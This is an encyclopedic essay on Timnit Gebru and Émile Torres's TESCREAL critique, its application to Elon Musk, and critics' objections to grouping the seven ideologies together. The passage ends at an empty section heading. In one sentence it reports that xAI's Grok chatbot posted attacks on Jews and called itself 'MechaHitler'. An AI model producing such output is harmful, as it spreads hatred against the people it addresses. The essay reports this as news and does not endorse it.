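# The TESCREAL framing of Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, applied to Elon Musk

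## What TESCREAL means and why Gebru and Torres group seven ideologies together

TESCREAL (pronounced "tess-cree-all") is an acronym for seven ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres introduced it in 2023. They argue that the seven form a single "bundle" that descends from twentieth-century eugenics and is a central reason companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks. They call a person who holds these ideas a "TESCREAList", and they count Elon Musk, who leads Tesla and SpaceX and co-founded OpenAI, among the leading ones. Critics dispute both the grouping and its application to Musk.

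### Origin of the acronym

Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team until December 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the effects of AI on marginalised groups.

Torres, who uses they/them pronouns, is a historian of ideas about human extinction who identified for about a decade as a transhumanist, an effective altruist and a longtermist. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 conversation with Gebru, Torres gave three reasons for leaving: they had begun to read scholars who were not white men, found the philosophical arguments for longtermism weaker than they had hoped, and studied utopian movements that turned violent.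 Torres therefore knows the movement's people and texts at first hand, and writes as a declared opponent who considers it dangerous.

The acronym began as shorthand. Gebru had proposed a paper on how eugenic thought influences the push for AGI, but the draft kept stalling because each mention of an influential person required a list of the several movements that person belonged to. Torres suggested using the ideologies' first letters, roughly in the order the ideologies appeared. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres describes coining the term, while DAIR's *TESCREAL* page credits both Torres and Gebru.

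Gebru and Torres made their argument publicly before their paper appeared. Gebru gave a keynote at an IEEE conference on trustworthy machine learning, held in North Carolina on 8–10 February 2023. Arthur's *Reflections on SaTML 2023* (2023), a blog post from an AI company whose researchers attended, reports that her answer to whether anyone should try to build AGI was a resounding no. She made a similar case at Stanford on 15 February. Solana's *Robots are Racist*, a hostile commentary from that spring, suggests that she already used the acronym in her recorded talk. Torres followed with a social media thread on 13 March and a long Truthdig article in June. The journal First Monday published the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, in April 2024.

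### The seven ideologies

The definitions below follow Torres's usage, with the polemic taken out where possible.

- Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to enhance themselves radically, up to creating "posthumans", beings so altered that they no longer count as human. The hoped-for gains include indefinite life, much higher intelligence, control over one's emotions and new senses such as echolocation. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay against the acronym, gives a very similar definition.
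- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, active from the late 1980s and associated with Max More's Extropy Institute. Torres considers it mostly defunct and keeps the letter because later movements absorbed its people and its values, such as "perpetual progress".
- Singularitarianism puts the weight on the Singularity, a moment when technological change outruns human comprehension. In the most influential version, an AI system becomes able to improve itself, each improvement makes the next one easier, and a vastly superhuman intelligence soon results.
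- Cosmism here means the modern form set out by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, and not the Russian movement of the nineteenth century. Its followers expect humans to merge with machines, upload their minds, settle space and eventually engineer spacetime itself.
- Rationalism is the outlook of the community around LessWrong, a website that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members try to reason and decide better, often by putting numbers on uncertain outcomes. It has little to do with the older philosophical doctrine of the same name.
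- Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. One of its best-known ideas is to take a highly paid job and give the money away, which is the path Sam Bankman-Fried chose before he founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and went to prison for fraud.
- Longtermism, which grew out of EA, is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. In its strong form they are the main one.

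Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle because they regard the next three ideologies in the acronym as variations on it. They call longtermism the "galaxy brain" on top because it combines the themes of the others into one account of what the future should contain.

The account rests on very large numbers. Humanity might last another billion years on Earth and, if it spreads into space, at least 10<sup>40</sup> years. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped found longtermism, has estimated that the accessible universe could support 10<sup>58</sup> people living as computer simulations. About 1.3 billion people now live in what development statistics call multidimensional poverty. If every life counts equally and the aim is to benefit as many as possible, the future wins by some 49 orders of magnitude. The same arithmetic makes tiny changes in the odds of survival look enormously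 valuable. Take a 1% chance that 10<sup>52</sup> future lives are possible, which is 10<sup>50</sup> lives in expectation. Lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-20</sup>, is then worth 10<sup>30</sup> lives. (Bostrom, as Torres quotes him, put the value at a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is only 10<sup>20</sup>. The lesson he draws would be the same with either figure.)

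### Why they call it one bundle

Gebru and Torres begin by tracing the seven ideologies to eugenics, which they divide into two waves. The first started with Francis Galton's work after Darwin. Its supporters tried to change a population over many generations by getting people with prized traits to have more children and stopping people they deemed unfit from having any. The second wave relies on genetic engineering and, in prospect, nanotechnology and AI, which made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation without controlling who has children.

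In Gebru and Torres's account, transhumanism links the first and second waves of eugenics. First-wave eugenicists developed the idea by reasoning that if breeding could produce the best possible human, it could also produce something beyond human. Their main example is the biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. The modern movement, which formed around 1990, kept the aim and adopted the second wave's new methods. Some call the result "liberal eugenics", in contrast to the authoritarian programmes of the past, but Torres doubts that it would stay liberal in practice. The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* (2023) reports Gebru's objection that defining an enhanced human means ranking people, as first-wave eugenicists did.

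Because ancestry would reveal little about people alive today, Gebru and Torres also make a claim about current attitudes. They write in the abstract that racism, ableism, sexism and other prejudices of the old eugenicists "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". Their evidence is a set of statements and episodes. Several leading longtermists have cited Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and IQ. A former effective altruist told Vox that EA leaders had tested a scoring system that took points off members with an IQ below 120. Bostrom has listed among the risks to civilisation the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children than the gifted. These examples show that such attitudes exist among prominent members, but not that they are widespread.

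Torres also argues that each new movement grew out of earlier ones and that the same people appear in several, and compares the seven to suburbs that have sprawled into each other until no border is visible. Their standard example is Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s and posted a racist email to its mailing list. He apologised in 2023, but Torres objects that he apologised for a slur and never withdrew the claim about race and intelligence. Bostrom expects a Singularity and is a colleague of Goertzel, the leading cosmist. He also has close ties to the Rationalists. The Future of Humanity Institute, which he directed at Oxford until it closed in April 2024, shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and he is one of the founders of longtermism.

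Bostrom has links to all seven ideologies, but they differ in strength. His transhumanism, Extropian past and longtermism are shown by what he has written and the groups he has joined. His connection to cosmism, as Torres describes it, is that he works closely with a cosmist, and his tie to effective altruism rests partly on a shared building. Torres has better evidence in the history of Bostrom's concept of existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom first defined it in transhumanist terms, and a year later he widened the definition to include the utilitarian concern with the total amount of value the future might hold. He thus joined two of the traditions in one concept, which later became the core of longtermism.

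Gebru described the common thread a little differently at the Truthdig event. She said the first four letters of the acronym stand for transhumanist ideologies, while the "real" part, which covers Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, need not be transhumanist. She sees an urge to maximise some quantity of value in all seven. Torres agreed that utilitarianism has been hugely influential across the bundle, but added that a person can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian. By Gebru and Torres's own account, then, neither transhumanism nor utilitarianism is something every member must accept.

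Gebru and Torres argue that the seven also share a picture of how history ends, in which advanced technology brings abundance, immortality and a civilisation of trillions spread among the stars. In this picture, AGI is the most direct way there, but it might also kill everyone. Torres uses this to explain why people who seem to be enemies belong under one heading. "Doomers" such as Yudkowsky think AGI built under present conditions would end humanity, while "accelerationists" such as the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who for a time put the word "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, think the danger is small and want to go faster. The two camps disagree about how likely catastrophe is but largely agree about the paradise at stake, which is why Gebru and Torres speak of two sides of the same coin and of a secular religion. Torres fears that a utopia of nearly infinite worth, combined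 with a habit of adding up consequences, can justify almost any harm along the way, and quotes Bostrom's remark that even the worst disasters of the past are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

These ideas matter more because they moved from mailing lists into well-funded companies. Gebru recalled that ten years earlier most AI researchers laughed at such talk and could avoid the people who engaged in it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of two institutes that study existential risk, then invested early in DeepMind, the first prominent company with AGI as its stated goal. According to Gebru, Google's purchase of DeepMind alarmed Musk and others into founding OpenAI, and dissatisfaction with OpenAI led some of its staff to found Anthropic, with hundreds of millions of dollars from Bankman-Fried. Each laboratory presented itself as protection against the danger of AGI in the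 wrong hands while adding another competitor to the race to build it.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the First Monday paper of the same title, Jaiswal (2025) reports that Gebru and Torres argue that a system meant to do anything for anyone has no defined use, so nobody can design adequate tests for it, and that this alone makes it unsafe. They add that the race to build such systems consumes resources to the detriment of marginalised groups, and that talk of existential danger lets companies call themselves guardians of safety while escaping blame for the harm they do now. They urge researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead.

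Gebru and Torres do not claim that everyone in the field is a believer. Jaiswal quotes their paper as saying that "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews", and that some who work on AGI may not notice how close they are to them. Gebru likewise said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, came from outside the bundle. The Truthdig article also grants that Microsoft and Google want profit, but it makes the strong causal claim that the ideologies are "no less integral" than the profit motive. Jaiswal lists the paper's materials as writings by leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. These are well suited to tracing who influenced and funded whom, but poorly suited to finding out whether the companies would have pursued AGI for the money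 anyway.

### Who counts as a TESCREAList

In their June 2023 article, Torres gives two criteria for who counts as a TESCREAList and does not reconcile them. Torres first describes a TESCREAList as someone who "endorses most or all of this bundle", which, taken literally, means endorsing at least four of the seven ideologies. Later in the article, Torres proposes applying the word to anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies".

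The strict test requires endorsement, so applying it would mean checking a person's beliefs against each letter of the acronym. The looser test requires only two links, and a link could be a belief, a donation, a job or a friendship. Because Torres treats Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as kinds of transhumanism, a person who hopes technology will defeat ageing and expects a Singularity meets the looser test even with no interest in ethics or the far future.

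Torres gives six examples under the looser test: Bostrom, Yudkowsky, the philosopher and EA co-founder William MacAskill, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Bankman-Fried and Musk. Torres cites Musk's praise for longtermist writing and his brain-implant company, Neuralink, which are enough to link him to two of the seven ideologies.

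## The case that Elon Musk is a TESCREAList

Torres attributed these ideas to Musk before the acronym existed. In Salon's *How Elon Musk sees the future* (2022), they argued that his decisions make the most sense if he is seen as a longtermist like Bostrom. Torres wrote that both men want to colonise space quickly, want brain implants that enhance intelligence, fear superintelligent machines, and seem to worry about less gifted people having too many children. Torres reused most of this evidence a year later, when they began calling Musk a TESCREAList.

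### Musk's statements about longtermism

The best-known evidence is Musk's comment on MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. After MacAskill announced that readers could pre-order it, Musk (2022) responded on 2 August 2022: "Worth reading. This is a close match for my philosophy."

These are Musk's own words and good evidence that he sympathises with longtermism, but it is less clear how much he was agreeing to. MacAskill's announcement presented only moderate longtermism, so Musk was not endorsing the strong form. Musk also made the remark before the book came out later that month, although Torres wrote in Truthdig that he made it afterwards. He may have read an advance copy, or he may just have liked a one-sentence description.

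The line calling Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" "Likely the most important paper ever written" is weaker evidence than it usually appears, because Musk retweeted it but didn't write it. Torres wrote in Salon two months later that Musk had retweeted a link to the paper on 24 May 2022, and attributed the line to "the original tweet". Later retellings make it easy to take the praise for Musk's. Torres wrote in Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'* that Musk retweeted the link "along with the line", and a 2025 profile in the Deccan Herald used much the same phrasing.

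Torres conceded in 2022 that a retweet is not always an endorsement, but thought this one looked like one, partly because Musk had recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* soon after it appeared in 2014. The retweet and the recommendation are fair evidence that Musk is interested in Bostrom's work, but they do not establish that he accepts the paper's utilitarian reasoning.

In Truthdig, Torres also quotes two remarks by Musk that sound like longtermism. In one, Musk speaks of "a duty to maintain the light of consciousness". In the other, he says that what matters is "maximizing cumulative civilizational net happiness over time". Musk has kept using the image of light, so it is certainly his. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk makes the case for why his $2.2 trillion tech empire* that Musk argued at Davos in January 2026 that consciousness may exist only on Earth, so people must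 do everything possible to keep its light from going out. He presented Tesla and SpaceX as extensions of that belief.

The remark about happiness matters more for Torres's argument, because it is the only one of these pieces of evidence in which Musk sounds like a utilitarian. Torres quotes only part of it, with words left out. In a 2022 TED interview, which Torres quotes at length in Salon, Musk gave a different reason for wanting more consciousness. He said his philosophy was to expand its "scope and scale", both "biological and digital", so that we may better understand the universe. He wanted more minds because they could ask better questions, rather than for the happiness a utilitarian would value. The word "digital" does support Torres's argument, because it means the minds Musk hopes for need not be human.

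### Neuralink, Mars and birth rates

Torres calls Neuralink a plain example of transhumanism and has repeatedly said it aims to "jump-start the next stage of human evolution". In the April 2024 Truthdig article *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Torres credits that wording to the website Futurism, not to Musk, and credits the phrase about merging human brains with AI to Vox.

In Axios' *Elon Musk* interview, Musk said that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI. He gave a defensive reason, which was that digital intelligence will far exceed biological intelligence and people need some way to keep up. *Elon Musk Says Human Consciousness Could Live Inside Robots Within 20 Years* (Alleyne, 2025) reports that he later told Tesla's shareholders that Neuralink could allow human minds to live inside Tesla's Optimus robots. Whatever his motive, Musk fits the usual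 definition of a transhumanist because he builds brain implants and expects them to do this.

Musk's interest in Mars is harder to interpret. Torres treats a Martian colony as the first step towards filling the galaxy, and cites a calculation by Toby Ord, a longtermist philosopher, that settlers could reach almost all of its stars by moving only six light years at a time. Musk usually talks about Mars as a backup, and has called it "life insurance of life collectively" in case a nuclear war or a meteor ruins the Earth. The Deccan Herald also quotes a 2017 email to a Tesla lawyer in which Musk said he wanted a larger pay package so that he could put the money towards Mars and minimise existential risk. "This is kinda crazy, but it is true," he added. The email is better evidence than a speech because he did not write it for the public, but he was justifying a package worth up to $55.8 billion.

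The dates make it unlikely that longtermism gave Musk the idea of settling Mars. He donated $5,000 to the Mars Society in 2001 and started SpaceX in 2002. Bostrom published "Astronomical Waste" in 2003, and by Torres's account the word "longtermism" dates from 2017. Bostrom's writing may well have given Musk terms to describe an ambition he already had.

Musk's concern about birth rates is the most contentious evidence. In 2022 he posted that population collapse was "a much bigger risk to civilization than global warming", and he has said that if there are too few people for Earth there will certainly be too few for Mars. He also wrote that "the richer someone is, the fewer kids they have". In Salon, Torres connected this to Bostrom's worry about less intelligent people outbreeding the gifted, and to the eugenicists before him, but noted that Musk had not spoken of "less desirable" people.

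By 2025 Torres was making a stronger claim. In a Jacobin interview, *Tech Capitalists Don't Care About Humans. Literally*, which ZNetwork republished in full, they said that Musk "basically thinks that white people are superior". They cited an exchange on X in which someone posted that white people make up about 8% of the world's population, and Musk replied with "something to the effect of" the words "and declining fast". If Torres remembers the reply correctly, it suggests that Musk pays particular attention to the white share of the population, which it is reasonable to find troubling. But a three-word reply, quoted from memory, is not enough to show that he thinks white people are superior. Musk's other remarks on population decline concern humanity in general, and people worry about shrinking populations without holding any of the seven ideologies.

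### Believer or beneficiary

Torres thinks Musk acts on these ideas because he believes them. In the ZNetwork text, they write that he "sees himself as a messianic figure" with a part to play in cosmic history. On this reading, xAI, the AI company he launched in 2023, would build AGI, and SpaceX would get humanity to Mars and from there to the galaxy. If Musk succeeded at both, he would have done more than anyone alive to bring about the future TESCREALists want.

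At the Truthdig event, Gebru said that TESCREAL ideology suits billionaires because it never requires them to give their wealth to people who are alive now. In her account, their role is instead to use their money and intellect to save humanity, and the harm they cause looks small. Her example was what she called the biggest racial discrimination case in California's history, over the treatment of workers at Musk's factory.

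The two accounts are compatible, and Torres sometimes gives Gebru's account. Torres told Midlane, in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, that longtermism offers billionaires a "superficially plausible moral excuse for what they want to do anyway". In *Dark Shadows under the Ivory Tower*, a study of Musk's political language, Cuenca and Caro (2024) also find that longtermist logic aligns with his commercial interests.

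Musk's donations are some evidence that he believes in TESCREAL ideas. He advises the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of powerful technologies, and gave it about $10 million. Menhard, in *An odd and peculiar ideology*, lists Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute among the organisations he funded, though the Deccan Herald says this support was indirect, with the Future of Life Institute passing on part of Musk's gift. The sums are small for him, but they had no obvious commercial purpose.

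Gebru's account better explains how freely Musk uses the language of existential risk. He has applied it to AI, birth rates and "the woke mind virus". While spending money on a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, he told supporters that he thought it would affect "the entire destiny of humanity". A committed longtermist would presumably rank such threats by their probability and scale, but the Deccan Herald profile suggests that Musk calls a threat existential when he decides to fight it. Bostrom told the paper that he does not think Musk follows any one school of thought.

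### The timing of Musk's warnings

At the Truthdig event, an audience member called Musk extremely inconsistent about AI. Gebru replied that he had been "super consistent". She said that whenever he feels he cannot control a company that is trying to build AGI, he panics, predicts an apocalypse and then announces a company of his own. This claim can be checked against the dates of his warnings and announcements.

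The events of 2014 and 2015 fit this fairly well. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Musk warned the same year that with AI "we are summoning the demon". He co-founded OpenAI the following year, as TechRadar notes. Gebru remembered him complaining one day and announcing OpenAI "the next day", but the gap was about a year. Her account of his motive is better supported, because Musk has described it in similar terms. According to Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google*, he told a court that he wanted a counterweight to Google.

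He does not seem to have set up that counterweight to make money. In the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk proposes announcing a $1 billion commitment and promises to cover whatever others do not provide. In December 2015, he drafted an opening statement describing a non-profit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". His promise does not prove that he paid, but a man who only wanted a commercial rival to Google would have had little reason to choose a non-profit.

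Gebru did not discuss 2017, which fits her account less well because Musk was still on OpenAI's board and had not recently lost control of anything. That summer he told a meeting of American governors that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and asked for regulation, as Fortune (2023) recounts. The same year he tweeted that competition for AI superiority could cause a third world war.

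Gebru could answer that Google was still ahead in 2017. This would defend the pattern she claims, but also make it nearly impossible to refute, because Musk has never controlled the leading AI company. A warning from him in any year would count as a warning about companies he did not control.

In March 2023 Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Gebru said he announced xAI "the next day", but he announced it in July. The record still supports her suspicion. Fortune (2023) found a Nevada filing showing that Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs his family office, incorporated X.AI in March, and in April the Financial Times reported that he was talking to investors and had acquired thousands of Nvidia processors. So Musk was setting up an AI company at about the time he asked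 others to stop, and he launched it before the six months were over. This looks bad, although he did not strictly break the terms he had signed, because incorporating a company does not breach a pause on training very large models.

Musk did not become more cautious once he had his own AI company. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, Fortune (2025) judged that he had put speed before safety in his eagerness to overtake OpenAI. Earlier that week, xAI's chatbot had posted attacks on Jews and called itself "MechaHitler". He still warned about AI, telling Senator Ted Cruz in 2025 that there was a 20% chance of robots annihilating humanity.

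In September 2026 Musk backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. Gebru's pattern would predict this, since xAI was not in the lead. But Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who ran two of the leading companies, also backed the call. Since these rivals took the same position, fear of losing control to a rival cannot fully explain it.

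Gebru is right that Musk has twice responded to a rival's lead by issuing a warning and then starting a company. The dates don't show why he did so. Someone who sincerely feared Google's AI, and trusted himself more than Google, would have acted much like someone who wanted to own the technology and needed a noble reason. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger thezvi suggests that both motives play a part, and that Musk is trying to deal with the danger but in ways that let him justify what he does and sleep at night. That seems the most plausible reading of the record so far.

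### The charge of pro-extinctionism

Since 2024 Torres has also accused Musk of accepting the end of the human species. The charge depends on a distinction that Torres (2025) draws in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*. "Terminal extinction" means that *Homo sapiens* dies out, and "final extinction" means that it also leaves no successors, such as intelligent machines or radically altered humans. Torres calls someone a pro-extinctionist if they are horrified by final extinction but content with terminal extinction, provided that the successors are good enough.

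In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres adds a milder category, "extinction neutralism", for people who do not much care whether humans survive once posthumans exist. Torres thinks the difference disappears in practice, because posthumans would have better uses for the resources that humans consume.

Torres first applied the charge to Musk in *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, in an argument about Neuralink. Torres argues that merging brains with AI is a step towards posthumans, who would dominate the future while ordinary humans were marginalized or disappeared, possibly within decades. Torres considers this extinctionism in "an obvious and undeniable sense". It is not obvious, because a person with a brain implant still belongs to *Homo sapiens*, and Musk need not share Torres's prediction that enhanced people would push everyone else aside.

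Torres has a better argument against any attempt to move minds into machines. Someone could copy an uploaded mind, but one person cannot be in two places at once, so the upload would not be the original person. If that is right, the Optimus robots Musk imagines would hold replicas of people who had died. Philosophers disagree about this, and Musk evidently thinks the person would live on.

Later, in the ZNetwork interview, the journalist Doug Henwood quoted Musk as saying that humans are a "biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is a small program that prepares a computer for its main system at startup and then has nothing more to do. Henwood asked whether Musk meant that AI would leave us in the dust. "Yes, exactly," Torres replied, adding that superintelligent systems might multiply into a population that "simply replaces humanity".

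Henwood's version leaves out how Musk introduced the idea. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* gives both of Musk's posts on it in full. In August 2014 Musk wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was "unfortunately" becoming more probable. In April 2025 he referred to that post and wrote that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". He had moved from stating a fear to making a forecast, and no longer used the word "unfortunately".

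Musk does not express a wish in either post. Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* interprets him as all but saying in the later one that the point of humanity is to create a superintelligent AI that would supplant it, but he wrote about what appears to be happening and did not mention a purpose. In a third version, collected on organism.earth, he calls people the bootloader for AI and then calls merging with AI the "best-case scenario". He seems to have regarded the merger as a way for humans to avoid being supplanted.

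Musk says he is on the other side of this dispute. In late 2023 he posted that "the real battle is between the extinctionists and the humanists", and he counts himself among the humanists. He traces OpenAI to an argument about AI safety with Google co-founder Larry Page, who he says called him "a speciesist for being pro-human". Musk has an interest in telling this story, but it is consistent with what Torres reports about Page, who has called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and accused someone who challenged him of speciesism.

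Torres responds that Musk and Page disagree only about which successors should replace us. But Musk's concern about birth rates would be odd if he were content for humans to disappear. In 2024 he said, "If you don't make new humans, there's no humanity." Torres can reply that TESCREALists need humans to survive until posthumans arrive, and that Musk needs people to settle Mars. This reply is consistent, but it means Torres would count both indifference to human survival and anxiety about it as signs of the same ideology.

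A narrower version of the charge is easier to defend. Musk expects machines to hold nearly all the world's intelligence, is building such machines, and hopes for a future that includes digital minds. He has not said that biological humans must remain in charge of that future, or even that most people should stay biological. This comes close to what Torres calls extinction neutralism. But Musk also treats annihilation by AI as the outcome to avoid, and told Cruz that the alternative was "extreme prosperity for all".

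## Do the seven ideologies form one bundle?

Gebru and Torres could be right that the seven ideologies belong together even if they are wrong about Musk. Ideas can form a bundle because they have a common origin, because the same people hold them, or because they add up to one view of the world, and Gebru and Torres claim all three. Even critics from inside the movements tend to accept that the movements' memberships overlap. The dispute is mostly about how much one can conclude from that.

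### What Yudkowsky and Andreessen share

The bundle includes people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks people who delay it are responsible for deaths.

Ozy Brennan, one of the term's best-known critics, thinks it is useful here. Brennan is a rationalist defending their own community in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, and has little reason to concede anything. Brennan argues that the two men could not have this quarrel without agreeing on a good deal. Both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to decide its course, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares the two men to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and equal laws would be noticeable to a medieval peasant.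 The peasant would need a term like "liberal democracy" to follow the parties' arguments.

The comparison also shows how little such a term predicts. Nobody can tell from the word "TESCREAList" whether someone wants to ban AGI or build it quickly, just as nobody can tell from a politician's belief in liberal democracy how they will vote on a tax bill. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) recounts that Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that the Singularity was "a good thing" that people should help bring about, and that he now wants to "shut it down". Torres would have counted him as a TESCREAList at both times. Brennan also points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres is therefore closer than Andreessen to Yudkowsky on whether to build AGI now.

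Torres calls these disagreements "family disputes". Torres told Religion News Service that many effective altruists think society is not ready for superintelligence, while accelerationists think it is, but that both want to colonise space and build a "multigalactic civilization". For this reason Torres also includes "effective accelerationism", a movement for rapid and unregulated AI development that has no letter in the acronym. This is a reasonable account of the two camps' long-term hopes, but their disagreement about timing is serious if one side believes that building superintelligence too early will kill everybody.

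It is also unclear how much of this hope Andreessen shares. Brennan told the news service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world as the internet did. Many people in AI safety, by contrast, expect it either to kill everyone or to build a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures its energy, where people would live as immortals. This is hard to reconcile with Brennan's earlier claim that both men expect the future to become very strange very quickly. If the newer description is right, the two share less than Brennan conceded in 2024. But Brennan did not entirely withdraw the point, saying that many rationalists dislike Andreessen because their views are so similar, much as Lutherans most dislike other kinds of Lutheran.

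### Counting the letters

Brennan mainly objects that Torres rarely separates the assumptions behind a conversation from the beliefs of the people in it. An effective altruist may accept the case for worrying about advanced AI but reject transhumanism. Many people who work on AI have never heard of any of the seven ideologies.

Torres has answered part of this. In an FAQ published at about the same time as Brennan's essay, they denied ever claiming that everyone who identifies with one or more of the letters is a TESCREAList. They said that effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare, for example, would not count. The clarification is fair, but it fits poorly with the looser test Torres gave in 2023. An effective altruist who buys malaria nets and reads LessWrong has links to two of the ideologies, so they would pass that test.

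Under the stricter test, which requires someone to hold most of the seven ideologies, an enthusiastic transhumanist could qualify without having any view about charity or the far future. This is because Torres treats three of the other ideologies as variations on transhumanism, so that person could hold four of the seven. Someone who was a Rationalist, an effective altruist and a longtermist, but not a transhumanist, would hold only three and fail. The acronym in effect includes transhumanism four times, which makes the seven look more closely connected than they may be.

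Critics mock the inclusion of cosmism most. "I've never in my life met a Cosmist," said Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, in the Bayesian Conspiracy podcast episode *The Deep Lore of LightHaven, with Oliver Habryka (TBC episode)*. He had been in the field for about ten years, and added that he was apparently great friends with them. Brennan calls cosmism a near-synonym for Extropianism and jokes that without it the acronym could be "REALEST".

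Torres's argument does not require many people to call themselves cosmists, because people can adopt cosmist ideas without using the name. Torres's example is Altman, who has expressed belief in a merger of humans and machines and has suggested that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants". These views resemble what Goertzel calls cosmism, but they resemble transhumanism equally, so it is not clear what listing cosmism separately adds.

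### Incompatible doctrines

Some of the criticism comes from the political left. James Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which promotes "technoprogressive" politics, meaning support for new technology and for sharing its benefits. In June 2023, he and Eli Sennesh, now a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, published *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, an essay arguing that the framing is a left-wing conspiracy theory and that it groups together philosophies with incompatible tenets. They made the same argument in 2025 on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

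The charge that the TESCREAL framing is a conspiracy theory seems overstated. Conspiracy theorists claim that people are secretly coordinating, whereas Gebru and Torres rely mostly on published writings, known donations and public careers. They put people into an unflattering category, which is common in politics and does not require a plot.

Hughes and Sennesh are more convincing about the doctrines, because transhumanist hopes are compatible with very different politics. The socialist novelist Iain M. Banks imagined a society called the Culture in which people routinely modify their genes and change sex, benevolent AIs run things, and racial and gender hierarchies have disappeared. Someone who wants that future and someone who wants a libertarian space colony both favour enhancement, but they would disagree about who should own the technology and control its use. Gebru and Torres are especially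 concerned with power and inequality, and the shared label is a poor guide to people's views on those subjects.

Torres could reply that religions also contain incompatible doctrines. Torres describes TESCREAL as a "secular religion" with room for a "clash of eschatologies", meaning rival accounts of how history ends. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard who has written a book on technology as a religion, similarly told Religion News Service that the disputes were skirmishes between "sects or denominations". The comparison helps explain why enemies might belong in one group, but it also makes it harder to infer what any given member believes. Quakers and crusaders, for example, are both Christians but have opposing views of war.

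### Thought experiments and plans

Torres considers the bundle dangerous because its adherents might act on their most extreme conclusions. Brennan replies that Torres treats thought experiments as plans. In one of them, Yudkowsky argued that it would be better to torture one person than to let each of a vast number of people, more than there are atoms in the universe, get a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan observes that no one could ever face this choice, and that analytic moral philosophers often use repugnant cases to find where people's intuitions conflict with their stated principles.

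Brennan says much the same about the arithmetic of existential risk. Taken literally, it implies that killing several people could be right if it made extinction very slightly less likely. Philosophers call arguments of this kind "Pascal's mugging", and Brennan says that people in the movement generally regard them as paradoxes and try to resolve them. Members also talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument once its conclusions become monstrous. Their institutions are more conventional than the thought experiments suggest. 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers service, has consistently advised against harmful jobs, and large funders divide their money between people alive now and future generations.

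This is a good answer to the claim that TESCREALists are acting on such conclusions, for which Brennan finds little evidence, but a weaker answer to the claim that they might. Brennan cites studies by the philosophers Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel showing that ethicists mostly ignore their own findings in daily life, and says that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual because they act on some of theirs. Brennan also concedes that it is hard to find a principled point at which to stop following arguments toward extreme conclusions. In that case, everyone else's protection depends on the good judgement of individual members, and Torres has some reason to worry about it.

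Bankman-Fried is the obvious case to raise against Brennan, who answers that every large movement has people who do evil things and that effective altruists universally condemned Bankman-Fried's fraud. The condemnation came after the fraud was exposed, so it is weak evidence of whether the movement would restrain such a person beforehand. However, it is uncertain whether his philosophy led him to steal. People with no interest in ethics also commit fraud, and a cryptocurrency exchange with few controls gave him plenty of opportunity.

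### The same people in several movements

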